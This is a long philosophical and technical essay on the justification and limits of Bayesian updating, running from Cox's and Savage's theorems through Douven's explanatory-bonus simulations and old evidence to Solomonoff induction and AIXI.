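In 2006, Hilary Greaves and David Wallace extended the accuracy approach to updating. They proved that, under a strictly proper measure, conditionalizing is the plan with the highest expected accuracy according to a person's prior. The pump example is one case of this result. The result has the same limit as that example, because the expected accuracy is calculated from the person's own prior, which may be foolish.

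Douven (2020), in *The Ecological Rationality of Explanatory Reasoning*, objects that the person judges the next update using beliefs they are about to revise, and that the most accurate next step need not lead to the most accurate beliefs in the long run. Later versions of the theorem answer the second objection by adding up accuracy over a series of updates. Conditionalization still has the highest expected accuracy, however earlier and later times are weighted. The first objection remains, but it would also count against any kind of planning.

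In 2020 Briggs and Pettigrew published an argument that doesn't rely on the person's own expectations. They assess the prior and the updating plan together, adding up the penalties before and after the evidence. The person in the betting example has credences of 0.4 in "E and H", 0.1 in "E but not H" and 0.5 in "not E", and plans to move to 0.6 in H on learning E. A rival has priors of 0.34, 0.175 and 0.485 in the same propositions and conditionalizes, so the rival's credence in H becomes 0.66 if E is true.

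| What is true | Penalty with the plan to move to 0.6 | Penalty for the rival |
|---|---|---|
| E and H | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| E but not H | 1.94 | 1.90 |
| Not E | 0.42 | 0.41 |

The rival does better in every case. Such a rival exists whenever a prior is paired with a plan that departs from conditionalization, and only then. This argument is stronger than the one from expected accuracy, but its conclusion is weaker, because the rival has a different prior and ends up at 0.66 rather than 0.8. The person therefore has reason to change either the prior or the plan, but the theorem doesn't determine which.

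Like the Dutch book arguments, the accuracy arguments support part of the standard claim. They give a better reason for it, because anyone who forms beliefs has a reason to want them to be accurate.

### Cox's theorem

Physicists and computer scientists often prefer an argument that involves neither bets nor penalties, published in 1946 by the American physicist Richard Cox. Cox asked what rules a numerical measure of plausibility would have to obey to extend ordinary logic. He assumed that the plausibility of "not A" depends only on that of A, and that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on how plausible A is and how plausible B would be if A were true. If these last two plausibilities are x and y, then the plausibility of "A and B" is F(x, y) for some function F.

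Three propositions can be combined in two ways, by joining the first two and then adding the third, or by joining the last two to the first. Both must give the same answer:

F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z)).

If F is also continuous and always increases with x and y, every solution is multiplication on some scale. This gives the rule P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A). A similar argument about "not" shows that, after a further change of scale, the plausibilities of A and not-A add up to 1. Any measure that satisfies the assumptions is therefore probability, though possibly on a different scale.

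But the equation for F has to hold only for plausibilities that actually occur. A six-sided die has finitely many outcomes, so only finitely many plausibilities occur, too few to determine F. In 1999 the computer scientist Joseph Halpern gave a finite counterexample, a measure that satisfies Cox's assumptions but can't be rescaled into a probability. *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian*, an informal online essay, objects that a theorem meant to govern all reasoning therefore fails for a roll of a fair die. One can repair the theorem by assuming that plausibilities fill the whole range between impossible and certain, or by requiring consistency across repeated events. According to the essay, these repairs need unusual assumptions, which make a claim to universality doubtful.

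The repairs seem reasonable if one wants a single system that works for every problem, including one with a great many dice. Cox also assumes from the start that a single number can represent how plausible something is. This is more controversial, since even some Bayesians think that a person with little evidence should have a range of credences, say from 0.2 to 0.6. His theorem also concerns how plausible B would be *given* A, so it doesn't settle what to believe after learning A, and Hacking's gap between Bayes' theorem and conditionalization remains. Cox's theorem therefore supports the standard claim for credences at one time, provided that they are single numbers.

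### Savage's theorem

Savage's theorem derives credences from preferences. For instance, someone who would rather win £100 if it rains than if it snows must think rain more likely. Savage's axioms constrain such preferences enough to determine exact probabilities.

The theorem establishes only that the person chooses *as though* maximizing expected utility. The same choices fit other descriptions. For example, the person's degrees of belief could be the squares of Savage's probabilities, if the person took their square roots before choosing. The choices would be identical, although the squared numbers do not generally obey the axioms of probability. So the theorem supports neither the procedure claim nor the explanation claim. It supports the standard claim only as far as rationality requires Savage's axioms of preference. Savage himself thought that the theory fitted only "small worlds"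 whose possibilities someone can set out in advance.

Most criticism of the axioms has concerned the *sure-thing principle*, which says that if two acts have the same result in some event, the choice between them should not depend on what that result is. The economist Maurice Allais showed in the 1950s that many people violate it. Yudkowsky adapts his example in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, but most also prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first preceded by a coin toss that gives a 50 per cent chance of getting nothing, whichever option one chooses, so no utilities for the two prizes fit both preferences.

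Yudkowsky shows how these preferences can lose a person money. A switch is set to the $1 million option. Before the coin toss, the person pays a penny to switch to the $5 million gamble. If the toss allows the game to go ahead, they now prefer the certain $1 million and pay another penny to switch back, so they have spent two cents and the switch is back where it started.

This works only on someone who doesn't look ahead. A person who foresees switching back won't pay the first penny. Another might make the first switch and resolve not to switch back. Yudkowsky would say that either person has to give up acting on one of their preferences. That is true, but it is a weaker claim than saying that anyone with those preferences will lose money.

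### Wald's theorem and useless estimators

Yudkowsky describes his examples as intuitive sketches and names the *complete class theorem* of the statistician Abraham Wald as the real argument for expected utility. In the 1940s, Wald compared whole rules for turning observations into actions. For the pump, one ultrasonic test allows four such rules, and each has one average cost if the pump is cracked and another if it is sound.

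| Rule | Average cost if cracked | Average cost if sound |
|---|---|---|
| Always keep | £1,000 | £0 |
| Replace after an alarm | £280 | £18 |
| Always replace | £200 | £200 |
| Replace if there is *no* alarm | £920 | £182 |

The last rule is dominated, since replacing after an alarm is cheaper in both cases. Statisticians call the other three *admissible*, meaning that no rule dominates them. Each is also the best rule for some priors. Always keeping the pump is best if the prior credence in a crack is below about 2 per cent, always replacing it is best above about 70 per cent, and replacing after an alarm is best in between. Wald proved that, under certain conditions, every rule either is the best one for some prior or is no better in any case than a rule that is.

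Wald's theorem is impressive because it doesn't assume the person has credences. Instead, it derives priors from comparing losses. It also comes closer than the other arguments to supporting the explanation claim, because any good statistical method will either match what some Bayesian would do or do no better.

But admissibility is a low standard. Suppose someone has to estimate how often a bent coin lands heads, and always answers "30 per cent", whatever the tosses show. If the true figure is 30 per cent, the error is always zero. Any rule that sometimes gives another answer will do worse in that case, so no rule dominates this useless estimate. It is also the Bayesian estimate for someone who was certain of 30 per cent before the first toss. *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* cites constant estimators like this one to show that we can't use Wald's theorem to tell good priors from terrible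 ones.

The essay also argues that the theorem explains less than it seems to. Its conditions may not hold for difficult problems with infinitely many possibilities. *Least squares*, the most widely used way of fitting a straight line to data, has errors that average out to zero whatever the true line is, and no genuine prior gives exactly that method. A prior spread over an enormous range comes close, but few people would believe such a prior, and statisticians had independent proofs that least squares works well. In this case, at least, the matching prior came after the method and does little to explain its success. A Bayesian can reply that the match still shows when least squares will do badly, which is when there is good reason to expect a particular kind of line. The prior is then useful for criticizing the method, as in the case of the grammar checker, but it still isn't the reason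 the method works.

### Whether preferences must be complete

Savage's axioms also assume that preferences are *complete*, meaning that of any two options, a person must prefer one or be exactly indifferent between them. A common claim, on which some writers base predictions about advanced AI, is that theorems show agents will pursue dominated strategies unless they act as expected-utility maximizers. *There are no coherence theorems*, a 2023 post, argued that the completeness assumption undermines this claim. Wald also assumes completeness, by giving every outcome a numerical loss. Dutch book arguments restrict credences but not preferences.

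Completeness is a real restriction. Someone may have no preference between a career in law and one in music. If they were exactly indifferent, an extra £100 a year for the lawyer would make them prefer law. For most people it wouldn't, so their preferences are incomplete.

One argument against gaps in preferences is that they can leave a person worse off. Suppose this person holds an offer of a law job with the extra £100. They swap it for the music job, since they don't prefer either, and then swap the music job for the law job *without* the extra £100, for the same reason. They now have something worse than they started with, but their preferences didn't require either swap. The post proposes a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one already turned down. A person who foresees the offers can follow this policy without ever acting against a preference, and will never lose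 out in this way.

John Wentworth and David Lorell answered later that year that an agent with gaps in its preferences can gain by filling them in. For example, a charity might be run by two people, one of whom cares only about schools and the other only about forests, and each can veto any change. A fair coin will determine which of two offers they receive. One offer would add three units to schools and take one from forests, and the other would do the reverse. If they wait, one of them will veto whichever offer comes. If they agree in advance to accept either, each gains one unit on average. So both prefer to commit, and the charity will then act as though it had an exchange rate between schools and forests.

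This argument gives good reason to expect gaps in preferences to shrink, but not to vanish. It works only if the chances are known and the agreement can be made binding. Any rate of exchange between one third and three would fit the charity's agreement, so the charity could still have no preference about trades at rates within that range. The post seems right that none of the theorems shows that an agent with incomplete preferences must complete them.

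The objection is weaker against Bayesian updating than against expected utility. A person can have gaps in their preferences about careers and still have precise credences about rain that they update by conditionalization. Beliefs can have similar gaps, however. Suppose someone will pay up to $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if A is true, will sell one for no less than $80, and refuses to trade in between. This range alone doesn't allow the bookmaker who relied on a single fair price to exploit them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a weaker version of the axioms that permits such ranges and has its own Dutch book argument.

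### A bonus for the best explanation

The arguments for conditionalization face a more concrete test when there is a definite rival to compare it with. People often favour the hypothesis that best explains what they have seen. A Bayesian can allow for this by giving good explanations a higher prior, or by noting that they make the evidence more likely. Van Fraassen described a rule that goes further, and Douven has developed and defended it. It adds a bonus to the best explanation each time evidence comes in:

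new credence in H = (P(H) × P(E | H) + bonus for H) / total of the same quantity over all hypotheses.

If the bonus is zero, this is Bayes' theorem. Suppose a coin's chance of landing heads is 0, 10, 20, and so on up to 100 per cent, and these eleven hypotheses are equally likely at first. If the first toss lands heads, the best explanation is the hypothesis closest to the observed frequency, namely that the coin always lands heads. Conditionalization raises the credence in that hypothesis from 9 to 18 per cent. With a bonus of 0.05, it rises to 26 per cent.

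Some evidence suggests that people reason in this way. Douven describes an experiment that he and Jonah Schupbach ran with two urns. One contained 30 black balls and 10 white, and the other 15 black and 25 white. The experimenter chose an urn by tossing a coin and drew ten balls from it. After each draw, participants rated how well each urn explained the draws so far and how likely it was that the first urn was the source. The explanation ratings and the true probabilities together predicted participants' credences much better than the true probabilities alone.

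Van Fraassen objected that anyone who plans to follow such a rule is open to Lewis's bets. In the coin example, with a ticket that pays $100 if the coin always lands heads, the certain loss is about $3.70. Douven replies that people willingly spend money when they get something worthwhile in return, as when they dine out knowing that it costs more than eating at home. He suggests that the benefit of the bonus is speed.

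To test this, Douven simulated 1,000 sequences of 500 tosses for each possible coin and counted how many tosses each rule needed to reach a credence above 0.9 in the true hypothesis. When the coin always landed heads, the bonus rule needed 14 tosses and conditionalization 23. For most other coins, the bonus rule typically reached that level around the hundredth toss, and conditionalization well after that. The bonus rule had a somewhat higher average Brier penalty for most coins, but none of the differences was statistically significant. After ten tosses of a fair coin, there is about a 75 per cent chance that the bonus goes to a false hypothesis.

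Douven then looked for a setting in which speed matters. He simulated doctors in an intensive care unit who receive one test result at a time and must work out which of eleven conditions a patient has. The patient's risk of death rises over time. The right treatment lowers it and a wrong one raises it. Each doctor treats the patient as soon as one hypothesis has a credence above 0.9. At the start, 50 doctors used conditionalization and 150 used one of three rules that give a bonus for explanation. Each treated 100 patients. The half of the doctors whose patients did best went on to the next generation, along with a copy of each. After 100 generations, no Bayesian doctors remained in any of the 100 runs of the simulation. The most common survivor was the simple bonus rule, with a bonus of about 0.01. Douven estimated that it saved 24 more patients per 10,000 than one of the other two explanatory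 rules and 14 more than the other.

Pettigrew has defended conditionalization against arguments of this kind. He doubts that speed matters much on its own. An agent could follow a rule of ignoring the first nine draws from an urn of ten balls, then becoming certain after the tenth that the urn has exactly the mix of colours drawn so far. If the agent finds the truth at all, it does so at the tenth draw, so the rule counts as very fast if speed is measured only by when success is most likely to come. The rule is still terrible, because an agent who follows it is often wrong and can never recover.

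He also cites Peter Brown's theorem that if a person will use their new credences to choose whatever has the highest expected utility, conditionalization leads to the best choices in expectation, judged by their prior credences. The bonus rule can do better only if something stops the person from choosing that way. In one of Douven's other contests, players raise a hand when a credence passes 0.9. If a correct answer earns a point and a wrong one loses a point, a Bayesian would choose to raise a hand at any credence above 0.5. Such a contest therefore tests Bayesian credences combined with a threshold that a Bayesian would not choose.

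The same reply applies to the intensive care unit. The simulation assigns each patient's condition at random from the eleven possibilities that the doctors consider equally likely, so a Bayesian doctor's credences match the real frequencies. No doctor with the same test results could save more patients on average than one who used those credences to decide when to treat. As the patient's risk rises, such a doctor will often treat before any hypothesis reaches the 0.9 threshold. A small bonus pushes credences over the threshold sooner, which compensates for a threshold that is too high. Douven chose the threshold because studies suggest that real physicians use one, and he mentions that side effects of treatment might justify it, but the simulation scores doctors only on survival.

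So the result doesn't count against the standard claim. It is more of a problem for the procedure claim, because a doctor who can't change the threshold will save more patients by using a non-Bayesian update.

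## What Bayesian updating needs from elsewhere

Each doctor in Douven's simulation had a complete list of the conditions a patient might have, a sensible credence in each one, and test results that nobody had reason to doubt. Conditionalization doesn't supply the hypotheses, the prior or the evidence, so real doctors have to get them elsewhere. If these inputs have to come from some other kind of thinking, Bayesian updating looks like one part of a larger system.

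### A hundred black ravens

Three people visit an island with 200 ravens, and the first 100 they see are all black. Before the visit, each had a 50 per cent credence that any given raven there was black.

- Ana thought that every possible number of black ravens, from 0 to 200, was equally likely. Her credence that the next raven is black rises to 101/102, or about 99 per cent.
- Ben thought that the colour of each raven was like a separate toss of a fair coin. His credence stays at 50 per cent.
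- Cleo was certain, from an old survey, that exactly half the ravens are black. She has now seen all hundred of those, so her credence falls to zero.

All three are coherent and conditionalize. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a similar case to introduce the *problem of the priors*, which is whether anything besides coherence should constrain a person's initial credences.

Subjective Bayesians permit every coherent prior, including Ben's. Critics complain that this lets people believe almost anything, and some subjective Bayesians reply that shared evidence will bring people's credences closer together. Suppose two workshop owners start with credences of 1 and 33 per cent that a pump is cracked. After three positive tests of the kind described earlier, they will be at 91 and 99.8 per cent. Theorems show that, under certain conditions, two people who conditionalize must each be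 certain that their credences will merge in the long run. But the long run may be very long, and the conditions require, roughly, that neither person give zero credence to anything the other takes seriously. Ben is certain that the colours are like coin tosses, so no number of black ravens will bring his credences closer to Ana's.

Colin Howson defended subjective Bayesianism by comparing it to deductive logic, which requires premises to be consistent but doesn't provide them. This is a reasonable position, but it implies that good priors, like good premises, have to come from elsewhere.

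Objective Bayesians want priors to be unbiased as well as coherent. Their best-known rule is the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal credences to possibilities when there is no reason to favour one over another. But it can be hard to decide which possibilities to treat equally. Ana and Ben both followed the principle, but they ended up 49 percentage points apart because she applied it to the number of black ravens and he applied it to the possible sequences of colours.

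The same difficulty arises with a square whose side is between 1 and 4 centimetres. Spreading credence evenly over the length gives a probability of 1/3 that the side is less than 2 centimetres. Spreading it evenly over the area, which is between 1 and 16 square centimetres, gives 3/15, or 1/5. Harold Jeffreys and E. T. Jaynes looked for a prior that doesn't depend on the choice of units, and their approach gives every doubling the same credence. The length doubles once from 1 to 2 and twice from 1 to 4, while the area doubles twice from 1 to 4 and four times from 1 to 16, so the probability is 1/2 either way.

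That is an elegant solution for the square, but someone still has to judge that scale should make no difference here. That judgement can't come from updating, because it has to be made before the first update.

### A coherent delusion

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2007) argue in *Rationality of Belief* that being Bayesian is neither sufficient nor necessary for rational beliefs. To show that it isn't sufficient, they imagine a graduate student who is certain that he is among the best economists in the world. He gave zero probability to being less than supremely gifted, so when he fails his exams and updates by Bayes' rule, he concludes that his professors aren't clever enough to appreciate him. He is deluded, even though he may satisfy all of Savage's axioms throughout.

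Forbidding the student from giving zero credence to something logically possible, as many Bayesians would, hardly helps. Suppose he allows a one-in-a-million chance that he is ordinary, and that failing is a hundred times as likely if he is ordinary as if he isn't. After failing his exams, he still thinks the chance is only about one in 10,000.

So the standard claim can't be that coherence and conditionalization are enough for the best credences. A defender can add that the best credences also start from a reasonable prior, which the student lacked. This saves the claim, but only the added requirement explains what is wrong with the student.

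The argument that rationality doesn't require being Bayesian starts with two coins. A person has tossed one of them 1,000 times and seen 500 heads, and a stranger has just produced the other. Symmetry suggests a credence of 50 per cent in heads for both, although one figure rests on a lot of information and the other on none. The Bayesian approach does reflect this difference once the coins are tossed again, so Gilboa and colleagues go too far when they say it doesn't allow for it. If the person began by treating every bias as equally likely, ten heads in a row would now raise the credence in heads to only 50.5 per cent for the familiar coin, but to 92 per cent for the stranger's.

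Their example of an impending war is harder to answer. Past wars are not repetitions of a single experiment, so their frequency doesn't give the probability of the next one. People also know too much about war and peace to treat the two outcomes as symmetric and assign each 50 per cent. They think that in most real decisions people have too much information for a symmetric prior and too little for a statistical one. A precise credence would then be arbitrary, and it may be irrational to hold an arbitrary belief.

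Gilboa and Schmeidler developed an alternative in 1989 that uses a set of priors and judges each act by its lowest expected utility across the set. Suppose the pump's maker says only that between 1 and 10 per cent of its pumps have cracks. Keeping the pump has an expected cost of £100 at worst, and replacing it costs £200, so the owner keeps it. This rule is less cautious than Simon's max-min rule, under which the owner would replace the pump.

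The economists' case against always having a precise prior seems good, though a Bayesian may answer that people have to act, and that a general who moves troops to the border has in effect put some figure on the chance of war. The move shows only that the figure is above some threshold, and a range of credences can be above it too. The economists call updating itself "almost unassailable" as a norm, but complain that the theory doesn't help someone who wants to become a Bayesian find a prior to update.

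### Hypotheses that nobody has thought of

Once someone has thought of a hypothesis, they can find a credence for it. But conditionalization can only remove hypotheses from the space under consideration, not add new ones.

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, illustrate the problem with a food inspector who orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. The infection rate is 1 per cent in a kitchen that takes proper precautions and 20 per cent in one that doesn't. All five tests are positive, which has a probability of one in ten billion if the kitchen is careful and about one in 3,000 if it is careless. If the inspector began with equal credences, she should now consider it more than three million times as probable that the kitchen is careless as that it is careful. But she may well start to wonder whether her test strips were contaminated,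 which would have guaranteed five positive results. This seems a very good explanation, yet it was not among her hypotheses, so she has no credence in it to update.

Their repair starts by adding a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above", which has no numerical credence. When someone thinks of a new theory, they separate it from the catch-all. A second updating rule then keeps the ratios between credences in the old hypotheses the same. If someone's credences in two old theories are in the ratio 1:2, a new theory changes this to 1:2:x, so the first theory's share among the theories under consideration falls from 1/3 to 1/(3 + x). If x is 3, the old theories fall from 33 and 67 per cent to 17 and 33 per cent, and the new one gets 50 per cent.

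To find x, the inspector estimates the prior she would have given to contaminated strips and multiplies it by the likelihood of the results she already has. With equal priors, contamination is 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen. Even if she had initially thought contamination a thousand times less likely than carelessness, it would now be about three times as probable.

Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that, because the catch-all is not assigned a probability, every credence is conditional on the truth being among the theories someone has thought of so far. The philosopher John Earman objected to earlier proposals of this sort, arguing that decisions need unconditional credences. Savage's answer is that people always decide within a simplified "small world". That is a fair description, but people still have to judge whether the simplification is safe. The model also doesn't cover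 the decision to look for a new theory. An improbable result may prompt the inspector to look for one, but no updating rule will make her think of test strips.

A later paper identified a second drawback of the repair. A Bayesian with a fixed list of hypotheses is guaranteed to converge on the truth if it is on the list. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and De Heide, 2021) proves that the repair does not preserve this guarantee. It can fail because the agent can keep adding false hypotheses made to fit the data. "These five dishes are infected and no others" also gives the inspector's results a probability of 1, and she could invent another such hypothesis after every meal. The paper's own version restores a form of the guarantee by assuming that a new hypothesis predicted the past data exactly as well as the agent did. But then the five positive results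 no longer count in favour of the hypothesis that the strips are contaminated, and the inspector has to buy new strips to test it.

Another approach, which no inspector could carry out in practice, is to list every computable hypothesis from the start. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that this solves the problem formally, because no hypothesis is ever new.

### Is building models most of the work?

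Ngo's 2024 case against Bayesianism centers on hypotheses that no one has formulated yet. Bayesians often measure evidence in *bits*, where one bit rules out half of the possibilities, so thirty bits would be enough to single out one theory from a billion. Ngo argues that if every physicist with a doctorate in the field had contributed one usable bit on how to unify quantum physics and general relativity, they would have solved the problem many times over. He thinks they haven't because almost all scientific work consists of constructing models, and Bayesianism offers almost no help with that.

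Ngo also rejects the assumption that the items on the list are simply true or false. He thinks that models can be closer to or further from the truth, and that people should judge them as wholes. General relativity, for example, conflicts with quantum mechanics, so it can't be entirely right, but it would be absurd just to call it false. Treating a roughly true claim as simply true can also lead to false conclusions. The Earth is roughly a sphere, and every point on a sphere is equally far from its centre, but this isn't true of every point on the Earth's surface, because there are mountains.

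Bayesian commenters mostly disputed this second point. Some replied that the vagueness is in the language, and that one can ask for a more precise statement and give a credence to that. Others suggested treating a vague word like "large" as a cluster of cases, with ordinary probabilities for what belongs to it. One observed that a model can itself be broken down into propositions, as a computer program can into bits. Ngo answered that speakers often have no precise meaning in mind. Someone who predicts that humanity will be extinct in a century may never have considered whether uploaded minds would count as humanity. The replies show that a Bayesian can handle many vague claims, but only after someone has made them precise.

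There was much more agreement on the first point. One commenter described Bayes' theorem as arithmetic on top of carefully crafted hypotheses, and said the crafting was the hard part. Another noted that even on a forum full of Bayesians, people hardly ever argue by literally applying the rule. Participants in a public debate on whether COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory did try to apply it. This took a great deal of preparation and, in the commenter's view, mainly showed how heavily the conclusions depended on the priors.

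Ngo's conclusion is a version of the component claim. He regards Bayesianism as the right account of a special case, in which people have already constructed all the relevant hypotheses and exactly one of them is true. His argument about physics supports this well, though "almost all the work" is only his impression. The argument also refutes the procedure claim, if that means that Bayesian calculation is the whole of reasoning, because calculating over existing theories cannot produce a new one. It is weaker against the standard claim, because an ideal reasoner with every possible theory in view would have nothing to construct. But Chapman's doubt about norms that nobody can meet still applies, since nobody can list every possible theory of quantum gravity.

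### Mercury's orbit

Scientists usually test a new theory first against facts they already have. By 1915, astronomers had known for half a century that the point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts faster than Newton's theory predicted. That year Einstein worked out that general relativity implied the observed rate, and he rightly became more confident in the theory.

Clark Glymour argued in 1980 that Bayesians can't explain how evidence we already know can support a hypothesis. Someone who already knows the evidence E has a credence of 1 in it. For any hypothesis H, P(H and E) then equals P(H), so P(H | E) also equals P(H), and E doesn't support H.

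The usual reply is that likelihoods are still informative when the evidence is already known. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) illustrates this with a lottery. Once John has won, his win is certain, but the probability that a fair lottery would pick him is as small as ever. One can likewise ask how probable Mercury's orbit is under Newton's and Einstein's theories, setting aside that the orbit is already known. William Jefferys and James Berger did this in 1992 and found that the orbit favours Einstein's theory by about 30 to 1. The main risk is that someone who built a theory to fit a fact will overestimate how strongly the theory predicts it.

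This explains why the orbit is good evidence, but not how Einstein's credence could change on a day when he made no new observation. One proposal is that he learned that his theory implies the known orbit. But this is a logical fact, and the axioms of probability require a credence of 1 in every logical truth from the outset. The standard theory therefore has to be modified to allow learning by calculation alone. Earman adds the case of a physics student who hears that general relativity explains Mercury's orbit before she hears anything else about the theory. She rightly becomes less confident in Newton's theory, but she was never uncertain of the logical fact, so she can't have conditionalized on it. Wenmackers and Romeijn's rule fits her case better, since it lowers the probability of Newton's theory as soon as a new theory is added.

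An ideal reasoner would have had general relativity among its hypotheses from the start, with all the theory's consequences worked out, and would have updated when astronomers first measured the discrepancy. Old evidence is therefore no objection to the standard claim, but it is a serious objection to the procedure claim, because Einstein could not have reached his new credence by conditionalizing on anything he observed that day.

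### When the evidence itself is uncertain

Evidence can also fall short of certainty. Jeffrey proposed his rule, mentioned earlier with the muffled alarm, for cases like that of Mudrunner, a racehorse that does well on muddy courses. Suppose a gambler gives Mudrunner a 60 per cent chance of winning if the course is muddy and 10 per cent if it is dry, and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of mud. Her credence in a win is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 25 per cent. Then she sees a very dark sky, and her credence in mud rises to 80 per cent. Her credence in a win becomes 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 50 per cent.

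She uses the rule to get from an 80 per cent probability of mud to a 50 per cent probability of a win, but she gets the 80 per cent by looking at the sky. A strict Bayesian would have her conditionalize on exactly how the sky looked. Jeffrey doubted that people can always do that. For example, a listener who doesn't know whether he is about to hear Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud may be 90 per cent sure that it is Gielgud as soon as he hears the voice, without being able to describe what about it made him think so.

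Jonathan Weisberg found a problem with Jeffrey's rule. In his example, someone has a credence of 20 per cent that a jelly bean is red and 10 per cent that the lighting is tricky, and regards the two as unrelated. She looks, the bean appears red, and her credence that it is red rises to 90 per cent. Jeffrey's rule rescales the "red" rows of the table below so that they add up to 0.9, and the "not red" rows so that they add up to 0.1.

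| Possibility | Before looking | After looking |
|---|---|---|
| Red, tricky lighting | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Red, normal lighting | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| Not red, tricky lighting | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Not red, normal lighting | 0.72 | 0.09 |

If she now discovers a red lamp overhead, she should lose most of her confidence in red. But in the right-hand column, her credence in red given tricky lighting is 0.09/0.10, or still 90 per cent. This is because red and tricky lighting were independent before she looked, and the rule preserves that independence.

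Conditionalizing on "the bean looks red" avoids the mistake. Every bean looks red under a red lamp, so her credence would go back to 20 per cent. This works only if she can express the experience as a proposition and already has credences about how beans look in each kind of light. An ideal reasoner would meet both conditions, so this case doesn't refute the standard claim either. A real person has to notice that the lighting matters, and applying Jeffrey's rule doesn't ensure that she will.

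In *Against conditionalization* (1990), Bacchus, Kyburg and Thalos had already objected to the same kind of rigidity in ordinary conditionalization, which also holds certain conditional credences fixed. A gambler who has never thought carefully about how Mudrunner runs on mud may have little reason to keep her 60 per cent when it rains. Defenders can answer that she should have thought about it before, or that the rule applies only to people who have made a plan. Other Bayesians, such as Brian Hedden, reject basic rules for changing credences and hold that people's credences should depend only on their current evidence, whatever they believed before. The gambler can then drop her 60 per cent, but she needs some other account of which credences her evidence supports.

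## Whether one prior can serve for every problem

In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a single prior for every problem. If it worked as hoped, it would supply all the hypotheses and initial credences, and Bayesian updating would come close to a complete account of learning from evidence. Solomonoff's prior is probably the strongest attempt at a universal method, and it is defined precisely enough for mathematicians to prove what it can and can't do.

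### A prior over all programs

Solomonoff treated every problem as one of predicting the next symbol in a sequence of 0s and 1s. People can encode photographs, weather records and pump tests in that form. His hypotheses are programs for a *universal machine*, a computer that can imitate any other. A program n bits long has a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, which is the chance of producing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit. A 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit program about one in a million. The prior probability of a sequence x, written M(x), is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x.

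Learning is then ordinary conditionalization, which rules out every program that predicted the wrong bit. Because shorter programs start with more weight, many people see the prior as a precise form of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses.

Solomonoff's prior is also equivalent to a weighted average that includes every *computable source*. This means any rule for producing bits, with or without chance, whose probabilities a computer can work out. A fair coin is one example, and a program that prints the binary digits of pi is another. A source S that takes k bits to describe has a weight of about 2⁻ᵏ. The other terms in the average can't be negative, so for every sequence x,

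M(x) ≥ 2⁻ᵏ × S(x).

A guarantee about prediction follows from this inequality. Suppose that each prediction incurs a penalty of log₂(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to the bit that actually came. A probability of 1/2 costs one bit, 1/4 costs two, and certainty in the right answer costs nothing. The probabilities of successive bits multiply to give the probability of the whole sequence, so the penalties add up to log₂(1/M(x)). Someone who knew the source and used its probabilities would have a total penalty of log₂(1/S(x)). The difference is

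log₂(S(x)/M(x)) ≤ k.

For a source that takes 100 bits to describe, the total extra loss is at most 100 bits, however long the sequence. Over a million predictions, that averages at most 0.0001 bits each. If the source is deterministic, someone who knew it would lose nothing, so Solomonoff's entire loss is at most 100 bits. Giving the right bit a probability of 1/2 or less adds at least one bit to the loss, so this can happen at most 100 times. Giving it 99 per cent or less adds at least 0.0145 bits, so this can happen fewer than 6,900 times.

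That is a remarkable guarantee for a method that starts without any information about the source. But Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that it does not cover the first 100 predictions, which could all be wrong.

The proof also doesn't depend on simplicity, since it works for any list of hypotheses with any positive weights. If the data come from a source with weight w, the extra loss is at most log₂(1/w). In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) therefore doubts that the theory supports Occam's razor. With infinitely many hypotheses, nearly all must have tiny weights, but the proof doesn't determine which ones.

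In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended the prior to an agent that acts, which he called AIXI. In each round AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its hypotheses are all the computable environments, meaning rules for which observations and rewards follow any series of actions. AIXI conditionalizes on what has happened so far, then takes the action with the greatest expected total reward, giving later rewards less weight. The workshop owner decided about the pump in the same way, but with only two hypotheses.

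### No computer can run it

To find M(x) exactly, someone would have to know which programs will eventually print x, and no general method can determine this. A computer can approach M(x) from below by running more programs for longer. But a prediction is a ratio of two such values, and the ratio of two rising estimates can rise or fall. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no computation can approach the predictions steadily from below. The estimated predictions do converge, but nobody can tell how close they are at any given time.

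The philosopher Hilary Putnam proved in 1963 that no method that runs on a computer can learn every computable pattern. He was criticizing Rudolf Carnap, who had tried to define how strongly any body of evidence confirms any hypothesis. Putnam showed that, for any given predictor, we can build a sequence of bits that defeats it. At each step, we compute the predictor's probability that the next bit will be 1. If this is more than one half, we make the next bit 0, and otherwise we make it 1.

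Ana, who thought every possible number of black ravens on the island equally likely, can serve as the predictor. After she has seen n ravens, b of them black, her credence that the next is black is (b + 1)/(n + 2). Putnam's recipe gives the following sequence.

| Ravens so far | Ana's credence in black | Next raven |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | Black |
| Black | 2/3 | White |
| Black, white | 1/2 | Black |
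| Black, white, black | 3/5 | White |
| Black, white, black, white | 1/2 | Black |

The colours alternate, yet Ana never gives the right one more than 50 per cent. If she added "they alternate" to her hypotheses, she would have a new rule, and the recipe would produce a new sequence to defeat it. If a computer can run the rule, it can also print the sequence. So for every computable predictor there is a computable sequence that it never learns and that some other computable predictor predicts perfectly. Since Solomonoff's prior learns every computable sequence, this is another proof that no computer can run it.

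What Putnam's result means for Solomonoff depends on why computability should matter. One reason could be that nature is computable, but this is a large assumption. The statistician Mark Schervish remarked that, as far as he knew, nature isn't hampered by the same restrictions as statisticians. A more promising reason is that people can use only computable methods. Solomonoff's prior does almost as well as any such method on every sequence, computable or not, because the bound on its extra loss holds for each sequence separately.

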